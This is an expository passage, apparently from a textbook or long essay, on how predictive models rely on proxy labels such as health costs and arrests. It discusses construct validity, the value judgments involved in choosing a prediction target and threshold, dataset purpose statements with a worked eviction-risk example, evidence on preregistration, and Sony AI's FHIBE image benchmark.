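Much of the racial gap in arrest rates came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data cannot separate these explanations and include only crimes that the police knew about.

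For assault and robbery, arrest data seem to understate offending by Black people more than offending by White people, at least in these states. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes can only make racist policing worse, which may be right for drug arrests but doesn't seem to hold for these offenses. Arrests are still a bad proxy. A tool trained on them could rate a violent person in Memphis as safer than a similar person in Nashville, and it could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, whom police seldom arrest. Because the errors vary by offense and by city, no single correction, like dividing group B's costs by 0.7, would repair the data.

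The two cases also differ in what a better label would require. Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that someone could measure but hasn't, such as detailed health needs, from constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behavior. The health researchers found a better label in the hospital's own records, but no court has a record of all the crimes people committed.

Without such a file, even adding useful information can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Fewer crimes lead to the same arrest record there, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to commit one in future. But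 they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighborhood gives them a higher score, which makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can check the first relationship in the data, but the second involves the unobserved true outcome, so they have to argue for it from what they know about policing. In the study's simulations, leaving out neighborhood helped only when its link to behavior was weak.

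When a better label can't be obtained, another option is to change the model's inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes basing predictions on criteria that experts have defined with the real outcome in mind. This is a little like the medical examination in the hospital example, and it works only as well as the experts' criteria.

### Checking construct validity

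These cases raise the question of construct validity, or how far a measure captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach pair it with construct reliability, or whether similar inputs give similar results. Cost could be perfectly reliable and still be a poor measure of need. They describe validity as "always a matter of degree" and divide it into seven aspects. The table applies six of them to the two cases, mostly following their analysis.

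| Aspect | What it asks | Cost as a proxy for need | Arrest as a proxy for crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly yes, since sick people tend to cost more | Mostly yes |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care | No, it misses crimes without an arrest and includes false arrests |
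| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures of the construct? | It may appear to, if the other tools also use cost | It may appear to, if the other tools also use arrests |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something it should not? | Warning sign: few of the selected patients are Black, although Black patients are sicker on average | Unclear |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model left out? | No, patients with equal scores differ in health | Hard to check without other records of crime |
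| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients lose places to healthier White patients | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often |

The seventh aspect, hypothesis validity, concerns whether the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach admit it is hard to separate from predictive validity, and they do not apply it to either case.

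An ordinary test compares predicted cost with actual cost, while a check of predictive validity compares predicted cost with something else that should correlate with need, such as blood pressure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem this way, and could do so only because they were able to link the risk scores to health records.

Checking content validity would probably have caught both faults earliest. The check needs no model or test data, only someone to ask what besides health affects a person's medical bills. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. But Jacobs and Wallach applied these checks after others had exposed the problems. The right question is easier to identify in hindsight, and a team without anyone who knew that research might have found cost a reasonable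 proxy.

Convergent validity can mislead. If every tool a court might compare with COMPAS also predicts arrests, agreement between them shows only that they share a proxy. The public dispute over COMPAS had a similar weakness, because the journalists who accused it of bias and the company that defended it both judged its scores by re-arrests.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the construct and one quantity the model should not predict, such as race. The test adjusts the model's scores separately to fit each outcome and compares the average errors. A model passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the acceptable proxies better than the unwanted quantity. Failing to pass is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small.

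Coston tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. However, about 93 percent of the students were White, so a model that had learned nothing could also predict race with small errors by giving everyone a 93 percent chance of being White. AUC gives firmer support because it does not depend on the size of the groups. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the grades it was trained to predict.

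For COMPAS, the test did not establish that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict race or being under 25, though the result for race only just missed the threshold. Even a clear pass would not have shown the tool to be valid because, as Coston says, a model can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race while re-arrest remains a poor proxy for crime.

### If every label is a proxy, what makes one bad?

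Nearly every label is a proxy, so one might object that the faults of cost and arrests prove little. Even a person's height depends on whether we count their hair and shoes, as Jacobs and Wallach observe. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label assigned by hand as a product of both the thing being labeled and the annotator's judgment and circumstances.

A proxy is bad for a purpose when its errors differ between the people a decision compares and are large enough to change the decision. Repeated measurements with a good ruler are each slightly wrong, but the errors average out. The errors in the heights people give on dating websites follow a pattern, with men exaggerating more often than women, and by more. This matters when comparing men with women, but hardly at all when comparing men who exaggerate equally.

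The purpose matters as much as the errors, as it did with the employer's sales figures. For setting next year's hospital budget, cost would be exactly the right label. Coston gives another example, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The department wanted to detect welfare fraud and used inaccurate claims as the proxy, which put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud under one label. That might be good enough for correcting payments, but not for deciding whom to suspect of a crime. (Whether an organization has chosen the right construct in the first place is a further question.)

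Documentation can put the purpose and the proxy side by side. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks developers of health models whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". A useful answer would say more than yes or no. It would explain why the team expects cost to track need, for which patients it might not, which other labels the team considered, and whether they compared cost with any direct measure of health. A doctor or a health economist could then object before the hospital used the scores.

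People in the industry knew that their models predicted cost, and the actuaries' comparison openly scored algorithms on cost. Recording the target variable alone would therefore have changed little. Nobody seems to have written out the claim that equal costs mean equal needs in a form that others could check.

Writing the claim down does not make it true or correct any labels. Documentation also can't reveal a difference between groups that nobody on the team suspects. It helps most when the dataset includes a second measure of the construct, such as laboratory results alongside the bills, so that later users can compare the two. For arrests, a team can describe how policing varies between cities and warn against reading the labels as crimes, but it has no record of actual offenses to add.

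## Why choosing a target is a value judgement

A hospital with perfect records would still have to decide which patients its care program is for. It could choose the people with the most chronic conditions, because they are the sickest. Or it could choose the people likely to have the most avoidable hospital stays, because extra help from nurses might keep them at home. Both aims are defensible, but someone with six well-controlled conditions might get a place under the first and not the second.

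An accuracy test can show which of two models predicts hospital stays better, but not whether the hospital should be predicting stays at all.

### How much the choice changes

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference the choice of target makes. The researchers repeated the health-cost study's experiment with the same three targets, which were total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. They used linear regression models and a partly synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. As in the original study, they compared the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

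Each model's top group accounted for more of that model's target than the other models' top groups did. But for every outcome the researchers looked at, the share that the top group accounted for differed by less than five percentage points between models. The share of Black patients in the top group differed by more than ten percentage points.

Part of that gap is a measurement problem, because total cost is a bad proxy for need. But the other two targets roughly match the two aims above, and in the original study they too selected noticeably different groups.

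An organization can also combine targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe an "index model", which puts the separate predictions on a common scale and takes a weighted average:

score = w₁ × predicted cost + w₂ × predicted avoidable cost + w₃ × predicted conditions

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. A housing tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does something similar for homeless people. It adds up the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits within a year. Simple addition counts a jail booking exactly as much as inpatient mental health care, although it may look neutral.

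If a program has a fixed number of places, some patients will get one under some weights but not others. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the share of such patients the ambiguity of the task. It was nearly 5 percent with the three health targets. When they kept to a single target and replaced the best model with others that were almost as accurate, the ambiguity was slightly above 2 percent for total cost and just above 1 percent for chronic conditions. The comparison is rough because the paper defines the single-target figures as shares of the selected patients and the multi-target figure as a share of all patients. The researchers also used only some of the patients and features to save computing time.

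When the program took the top 10 percent, more than half of the patients selected were the same under every weighting. The hospital can justify their places without defending any particular target, but it has to explain to patients near the margin why it preferred one aim to another.

### The $50,000 threshold

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, someone may have to choose a threshold. One of the best-known thresholds in machine learning is the $50,000 income cutoff in UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than that in a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the dataset to a public repository in 1996 for benchmarking algorithms. More than 300 papers on fairness have used it since.

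*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that $50,000 was a high income in 1994, when the median was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicted that nobody earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right about 88 percent of the time for Black people and 89 percent for women. A standard logistic regression model scored 91.4 percent for Black people and 92.7 percent for women, compared with 85 percent overall. Most of its accuracy for these two disadvantaged groups comes from where the threshold is, although the scores make it seem to work unusually well for them.

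To test other thresholds, Ding and colleagues needed people's actual incomes, which UCI Adult leaves out. They found the original survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version of the dataset from it. Then they varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, trained a new model each time, and checked it against two common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires it to identify the same share of actual positives in every group.

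Accuracy, the size of the fairness violations, and the results of three well-known methods for making models fairer all changed substantially with the threshold. Achieving either kind of fairness reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. One method enforced demographic parity during training, and its violations of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people counted as positive that the researchers could hardly compare the methods on equal opportunity. A researcher who used only the standard version could easily conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

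This experiment concerns research findings rather than how people are treated, since UCI Adult isn't used to decide who gets or loses a job. It still shows how a threshold can serve different purposes. Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 in their main income dataset so that the dataset could replace UCI Adult, though they also offer other thresholds. *FETA* (2022), a paper on fairness in neural networks, used $30,000 because the earlier experiments had indicated that unfairness was most severe around that level. These are sensible reasons for choosing a benchmark's threshold, but a bank deciding whom to lend to would need quite different ones.

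### The argument from error

Philosophers of science were arguing about similar choices long before machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives an argument with four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
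4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as scientists, not only as citizens or parents. Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles. We would want much better evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles have no defects.

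The same reasoning applies to a prediction. Suppose a patient needs care with probability p. Let M be the harm of turning away someone who needs care, and F the harm of giving a place to someone who doesn't. Offering a place is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the hospital should offer a place when p is above 50 percent. If turning away a sick patient is four times as bad, the cutoff falls to 20 percent. More data may improve the estimate of p, but will not show how bad each mistake is.

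Rudner deliberately did not base the argument on how scientists choose their problems, because opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts and is not part of its method. A data scientist could likewise say that the client chose to predict cost and the technical work began afterwards. This reply concedes that choosing a target involves values but places the choice outside the data scientist's job. That boundary is hard to draw, because in the fieldwork described earlier, data scientists sometimes changed the target partway through a project for technical reasons.

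Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds value judgments throughout the scientific process. "Inductive risk", a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take similar risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. When errors could harm people, scientists have to consider those harms.

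One of Douglas's cases closely resembles labeling. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumors, and others re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different tumor counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling borderline cases harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while calling them cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

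Douglas distinguishes this indirect role of values, in weighing possible errors, from their direct role in deciding which problem to pursue. Choosing a target involves both. Values play a direct role when a hospital decides to help the sickest patients rather than prevent hospital stays. When it then accepts the number of diagnoses as its measure of sickness, it takes an inductive risk, and an error would harm people whose illnesses no doctor has diagnosed.

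Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, extends this line of argument to machine learning. Designing such a system requires tradeoffs that reflect values, and many of these decisions significantly affect people's lives, sometimes worse for some groups than for others. Biddle's main case is predicting whether someone will reoffend. Before training a model for this, someone has to decide whether a missed court date counts the same as an assault, and how many years to look ahead. Courts also sentence people for several reasons, such as punishment and rehabilitation, and a prediction of future crime is relevant to only some of them. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) argues that the core ethical debate about these tools concerns their purpose rather than simply their bias or accuracy.

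### Could the data team just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step of Rudner's argument, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thinks they should instead say how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. But if the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences for themselves.

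Machine learning seems to suit Jeffrey's division of labor well. Many models produce a probability, so the hospital or court can set its own cutoff. This works when there is a single, agreed target, and it is a good reason to publish probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

When a data team chooses what a model will predict, it makes part of the judge's decision. Suppose Ann has a 40 percent chance of another arrest within two years, very likely for something minor, and a 2 percent chance of an arrest for violence. Ben's chances are 20 percent and 10 percent. A model trained on all arrests gives Ann the higher score. A judge who cares mainly about violence can move the cutoff, but no cutoff will pick out Ben and not Ann. Nor can the judge work out the chance of violence from the chance of any arrest.

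In a related reply, Douglas argues that scientists take some risks well before they report a result, so the people who make the final decision never get to consider them. A regulator who receives a tumor count can weigh public health against costs to industry, but may not know how the pathologists classified the borderline slides.

One could rescue Jeffrey's proposal by reporting more probabilities. The data team could give the judge separate scores for violence and for any arrest, or give the hospital three health predictions and let it weight them. Similarly, a dataset can include incomes in dollars so that each user can choose a threshold. This returns much of the choice to the people who should make it. But someone still has to decide which targets to include, and can include only those that have labels. The common scale in an index model is also a choice, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues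 note that it influences the results.

Jeffrey admits that his view has serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of probability, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list laws without attaching probabilities to them. Rudner had already objected that anyone who reports a probability of p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by re-examining the form in which they must communicate their results. Dataset creators face a similar constraint, because they have to put something in the label column, and whatever they choose will suit some later decisions better than others.

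### Who should choose?

The client is the obvious candidate to make these judgments. The hospital pays for its program, knows what it is for and has to answer for the results. But a client's aims may conflict with the interests of the people it judges, as with the college that wanted to know how much each applicant would pay. Clients may also not realize that they are making a choice, because a manager who approves "a model of high-risk patients" may not have been told that "risk" means the patients' bills for the next year.

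The data team knows which targets the data can support, and often chooses one by default. Its members can foresee some errors that the client cannot, and Douglas argues that scientists should not ignore the predictable consequences of being wrong. They therefore have a duty to raise the problem, but no special authority to decide whether preventing hospital stays matters more than treating the sickest patients.

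Another possibility is to involve the people whom the model will affect while the problem is still being worked out, as Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) propose in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. Their method comes from system dynamics, a way of modeling how the parts of a system influence one another over time. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) explains that in the community-based version, people who live within the system help to define the problem, identify related issues and decide which interventions should come first. The method treats their experience as a valid source of data.

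Involving the people affected in choosing the target can help because they may know things the team does not. Patients who live far from the hospital, for example, could explain that they miss appointments because of the journey. If the choice of target depends on how bad each error is, the people who would suffer the errors also have a strong moral claim to help judge that.

However, the people affected do not all want the same thing. When a program has a fixed number of places, any target that admits one patient excludes another, so whoever decides which patients to consult may determine the answer. Some of the people affected, such as future job applicants, cannot be identified in advance. Participation also takes time, especially if organizers build participants' ability to define fairness and negotiate over it, as *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* recommends. A company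 might also hold the meetings and then use the target it had already chosen.

*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* reports that the participatory method has been useful in areas such as maternal and child health, food systems and alcohol abuse, but this does not show that participants choose better prediction targets. Participation seems most promising while the list of possible targets is still open, because outsiders can add a target or point out a harm without having to agree on the final choice. The client can then make that choice and take responsibility for it.

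### Recording the alternatives

Whoever chooses the target, later users see only the resulting label. In UCI Adult, the label records whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and the documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database". To reconstruct the data, Ding and colleagues had to identify the right survey and search more than 400 candidate variables. They recovered the incomes, but survey records cannot show why the dataset's creators chose $50,000 or whether they considered alternatives.

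Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgments "are being and might have been made". For a dataset, this means recording the targets its creators rejected as well as the one they chose. The hospital might write: "We considered avoidable hospital stays and the number of chronic conditions. We chose conditions because the program is for the sickest patients. The medical director made the decision. With the other target, 30 of the 100 places would have gone to different people." A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergency admissions would then know it needs a different label.

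An organization can also judge how much explanation its choice of target needs by counting how many of the selected patients would change under the other target. If 98 of the 100 patients would be the same under either target, a sentence is probably enough. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that if very few would be the same, the organization may need to think further about its choice, or even reconsider using a predictive model.

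A team can make this comparison only for targets it has data on. The employer in the hiring example could not tell whom supervisors' ratings would have favored, because only two offices kept such ratings. It could still record that it would have preferred them, so that anyone who later obtained them would know to try them as the target.

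## What a purpose statement contains and when to write it

Once a team has built a dataset, it knows which targets were easy to predict and which records were missing, and this can influence how it describes its original aims. Andrews and colleagues therefore want creators to write a purpose statement before they collect any data. They accept that datasheets cover similar questions, but object that creators answer them afterward and can adjust their answers to fit the data they ended up with. The objection is partly about how creators use datasheets in practice, since Gebru and colleagues tell them to read the questions in advance.

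### Why the purpose should be specific

Andrews and colleagues wrote their advice specifically for datasets of images of people used to test whether computer vision models are fair and robust. They argue against collecting "general-purpose" datasets of this kind. A team that hasn't defined a task will struggle to decide which images to include, how to label them, and what to ask people to consent to.

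Andrews and colleagues give the example of COCO, a well-known image dataset made for research on understanding scenes. COCO has no information about who the people in its pictures are, so researchers who use it to study fairness hire annotators to guess. This limits them to traits that people think they can see, and wrong guesses can harm the people in the pictures. Andrews and colleagues also cite a survey of computer vision datasets used in fairness studies between 2014 and 2021, which found that only eight of the 28 datasets were created with fairness in mind.

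But one general-purpose dataset can serve thousands of projects, and nobody can list in advance everything a broad model will do. Andrews and colleagues concede that their recommendations may not scale to datasets with billions of images. Their case seems strongest for data that people use to judge something, such as a model's fairness or a tenant's risk of eviction, because then someone has to know what the labels mean.

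### A vague statement and a precise one

A purpose statement can have six parts: the problem and its setting, the people affected, the construct and target, the intended uses, the excluded uses, and what would show that the dataset is unsuitable. These parts can cover both what Andrews and colleagues ask for and the translation that Bhardwaj and colleagues add.

Suppose a city wants to offer early help to tenants at risk of losing their homes. It could write, "The purpose of this dataset is to prevent homelessness and support vulnerable residents." That is unobjectionable, but it fits very different datasets and uses. The city could collect records of rent arrears in public housing or a list of people who have stayed in shelters. It could even give landlords a list of tenants to avoid, arguing that fewer tenancies would then fail.

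A precise statement might look like this:

| Part | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Problem and setting | The housing office can offer a caseworker and up to two months' rent to 600 households a year. It wants to reach tenants before their landlord goes to court. |
| People affected | Everyone who rents a home in the city, including lodgers and others without a written lease. Those we overlook may lose their homes. Some of those we contact may not want the city to know about their debts. |
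| Construct and target | "At risk" means likely to have to move out within six months unless someone helps. No record shows this directly, so the target is whether the landlord files for eviction within six months. Filings miss tenants who leave after a threat. We considered unpaid rent, but only the public landlord will share its records. |
| Intended uses | Caseworkers will use the predictions to decide whom to contact first with an offer of help. |
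| Excluded uses | Nobody may use the data or the predictions to screen rental applicants, set rents or investigate tenants. |
| Signs that the dataset is unsuitable | Before training a model, we will interview 200 people who recently left a rented home. If landlords had filed against fewer than half of those who had to leave, we will not use filings as the target. |

The setting limits which features the team can use. If caseworkers are to call before a landlord goes to court, the team can't use a court summons or an application for legal aid in an eviction case as a feature, because both come too late. A model that relied on either would do well in tests but be useless to the caseworkers.

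The number of places affects how the team should test the model. If the city has 50,000 renting households and landlords file against 1,500 of them, a model that predicts no filings is 97 percent accurate. Instead of measuring accuracy, the team should count how many of the 600 households that the model ranks highest later face a filing.

Describing the people affected makes it harder for the team to settle for the easiest data source. The public landlord's records may be tidy, but they cover only its own tenants. Lodgers may not be in any housing register, so the team has to find another source or admit that the dataset leaves them out.

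The six-month horizon determines which households the team can label. If the court records end in December, the last usable starting date is the end of June. The team can't label a household safe from an October starting date just because no filing has appeared, since the records don't cover the full six months. The team also needs to know which tenants received emergency rent money, because the statement says "unless someone helps" and, as with the child-welfare hotline, past help affects the recorded outcomes.

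The uses affect who gets access. Caseworkers need names and phone numbers, but landlords should get neither the data nor the scores. The city can write these rules into its agreements with whoever supplies the records.

The last part costs money, because someone has to find and interview 200 people. Suppose 80 of them say they had to leave, and court records show filings against only 28 of the 80. That is 35 percent, below the cutoff of one half, so the city has to look for another target. The interviews are imperfect, since people who left the city or are sleeping outside will be the hardest to find. The cutoff is also a judgment about how many overlooked tenants the city can accept, and it is easier to make honestly before anyone knows the result.

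A stated purpose can be too broad to exclude anything, as the vague statement is. A simple check is to ask the writers to name a plausible use, a tempting source of data and a possible result that their statement rules out. The precise statement rules out tenant screening, relying on public housing records alone, and using court filings after a bad result in the interviews.

Insincerity is harder to deal with, because the city could write every line of the table and still plan to pass the list to the police. No document can prove what its writers intend, but a specific one gives other people something to check. If the city says it only wants to offer help but also collects tenants' immigration status, which a caseworker doesn't need, a tenants' group can ask why. And if an investigator gets the list, the city can't claim that it always meant to allow this.

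### Why the date matters

Suppose the city had written no statement and discovered the problem with filings only after a year's work on court records. The team might then decide that the dataset had always been meant for offering legal help to tenants whom landlords take to court. That purpose is sensible and suits the data well, but the tenants who leave without a court case would have dropped out of the project without anyone deciding to exclude them. Nobody would need to lie, because people easily come to believe they expected what they found. Andrews and colleagues hope purpose statements will prevent this hindsight bias, as well as "purpose creep", the gradual spread of data into uses that people never agreed to.

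Scientists have tried a similar remedy, called preregistration. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues define a preregistration as a time-stamped, read-only research plan that researchers write before they collect and analyze their data. It is supposed to discourage p-hacking, which is choosing data and analyses to get a statistically significant result. It is also supposed to discourage researchers from presenting a hypothesis they thought of after seeing the results as if they had started with it. The city's change of purpose would resemble this second practice.

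Researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science*. All but two deviated from their plans, and only one study disclosed every deviation. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 300 preregistrations with the publications that followed. It found inconsistencies, including in how researchers collected data and how they measured the outcome, the nearest equivalent to a dataset's target variable.

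The evidence on whether preregistration reduces bias is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, although both would be expected if preregistration had curbed p-hacking. They had larger samples, with an average of about 960 participants compared with 537.

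Other comparisons look more favorable to preregistration. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, found significant effects in 81 percent of 26 preregistered studies and 97 percent of 489 others. In parapsychology, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports significant results in 16 percent of preregistered studies and 46.6 percent of the rest. Preregistration may not explain all of these differences, since researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

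The results are much clearer for Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Pick and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 44 percent of Registered Reports had positive results, compared with 96 percent of standard articles. Self-selection could explain part of this gap too. But unlike a time stamp, the format lets outsiders read the plan while the researchers can still improve it, and the researchers no longer need a positive result to get published. Pick and colleagues also describe a study of preregistered research that found less p-hacking only where researchers had written a specific analysis plan.

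This research is about testing hypotheses, so it doesn't show how well purpose statements work for datasets. It does suggest that writing a statement early achieves little if the statement is vague or nobody checks it. Andrews and colleagues propose peer review for purpose statements, modeled on Registered Reports. A conference such as NeurIPS could accept a dataset proposal before anyone collects the data, which would also reduce the financial risk of collecting data carefully. For the city, the reviewers might include a housing lawyer and a tenants' group.

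Another objection is that exploratory work has no fixed purpose at the start. The fieldwork described earlier found that data scientists often learn what they can predict only by working with the data. Claesen and colleagues similarly argue that in science, sticking rigidly to a plan can hold back discovery, and following a flawed plan is bad judgment.

But a team can say that it is exploring and set limits on what it will do in the meantime. The city could write: "We want to find out which records, if any, show that a tenant is in trouble before the landlord files. We will not rank or contact anyone using this dataset. If we find something useful, we will write a new statement before building a dataset for caseworkers." This leaves the target open but excludes the most harmful uses, and the team can record later changes against it. This approach works less well when people must consent to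 the collection, because they can't properly agree to a use nobody has thought of yet. In that case the team could start with a small pilot, or with records that don't identify anyone.

### A real case: Sony AI's FHIBE

All six people who wrote the 2023 recommendations later worked on the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset that put many of those recommendations into practice. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in *Nature*. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas.

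According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony AI created FHIBE to evaluate how fair and robust computer vision systems are across different people, cameras and surroundings. Users may not train models on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. They may not try to identify the people in the pictures or infer traits such as race, gender or religious belief. They also may not use it to evaluate certain tools, including those for emotion recognition and law enforcement.

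Some of these exclusions exist because the labels that make the dataset useful could also be misused. A developer needs labels showing who belongs to a group to find out whether a face detector works worse for that group, but the same labels could be used to train a system that sorts strangers by race. Alice Xiang, who led the project, explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team did not want anyone to train race or gender classifiers on the data, so it prohibited this.

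The purpose also shaped what the team collected. Most labels came from the people in the photographs rather than from annotators' guesses. The team asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, because people more often share their pronouns publicly. It recorded disability and pregnancy if people chose to disclose them, but published only totals. It left out children. Xiang told AIhub that including them would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but raised difficult questions about privacy and rights.

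The team also recorded details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera model, which helped it look for the causes of bias. For example, three face verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could respond by making a model less sensitive to hairstyle, without collecting more pictures of women.

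Pursuing this purpose had costs and side effects. The team collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or about $30 for each image it kept, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It rejected 5,855 images for problems with consent or copyright forms. To get varied, natural pictures, it let people submit old photographs of themselves, which made it harder to check that the sender was the person in the picture. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged fraud. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older people. It had planned to spread the images roughly evenly across 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people ended up underrepresented. Readers can see this shortfall only because Hutiri and Hoag report the plan alongside the result.

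FHIBE's documentation is less clear about what the team intended at the start. The team began collecting images in April 2023, and Hutiri and Hoag last updated the datasheet more than two years later, in September 2025. There is good evidence that the general purpose came before collection. Andrews and colleagues first posted their recommendations in February 2023, and an independent ethics board approved the project before collection began. The specific tasks are less certain. Xiang and colleagues list eight that they designed FHIBE for, including face reconstruction and sharpening low-resolution faces. Hutiri and Hoag list six applications that the creators had in mind, which don't include those two tasks unless "image editing" covers them. The difference hardly matters to anyone using the dataset, but a dated purpose statement would have shown which tasks the team had in mind at the start.

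The purpose also differs slightly from what people were told. Sony required invitations to say that the images would be shared publicly to "develop and evaluate" AI software, which could easily suggest training. The consent form referred to the narrower purposes in the datasheet. The difference favors the people in the photographs, but some people who declined the invitation might have accepted if it had said that the terms prohibit most training.

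According to Sony AI's *Register to access the FHIBE dataset*, users must accept the terms before downloading the images and must also state what they intend to do with them. Sony records who downloads the dataset, but Hutiri and Hoag say the company will not track how people use it. The exclusions therefore depend largely on users keeping their word, although they are specific enough for Sony to show that someone has broken them.

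The last part of a purpose statement describes the signs that a dataset is unsuitable, and Xiang and colleagues also supply material for this. FHIBE's pictures are less varied than those in datasets scraped from the web, and people usually stand near the center of the frame, fairly close to the camera. This probably helps explain why models did better on FHIBE than on scraped datasets in many tasks. A developer can use FHIBE to check whether a detector works equally well for two groups of people, but not to estimate how often the detector will miss someone in a crowded street.

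## Recording the first formulation separately from how the dataset was built

A team that discovers a problem with its data can rewrite the purpose statement to fit, but then nobody can see what it originally set out to do. It therefore helps to record the initial formulation separately from the creation scheme, as Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend. In the tenants' case, a creation scheme written afterwards would probably still record that the team used eviction filings, but it might not mention that the team did so because only the public landlord would share its rent records.

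In an earlier paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues treated the formulation as part of planning. Under their rubric, creators should have a plan for making the dataset and consider how their formulation of the problem could introduce bias. This follows the practice of data curators, who write a data management plan at the start and use it to guide the rest of the work.

### How the reasons get lost

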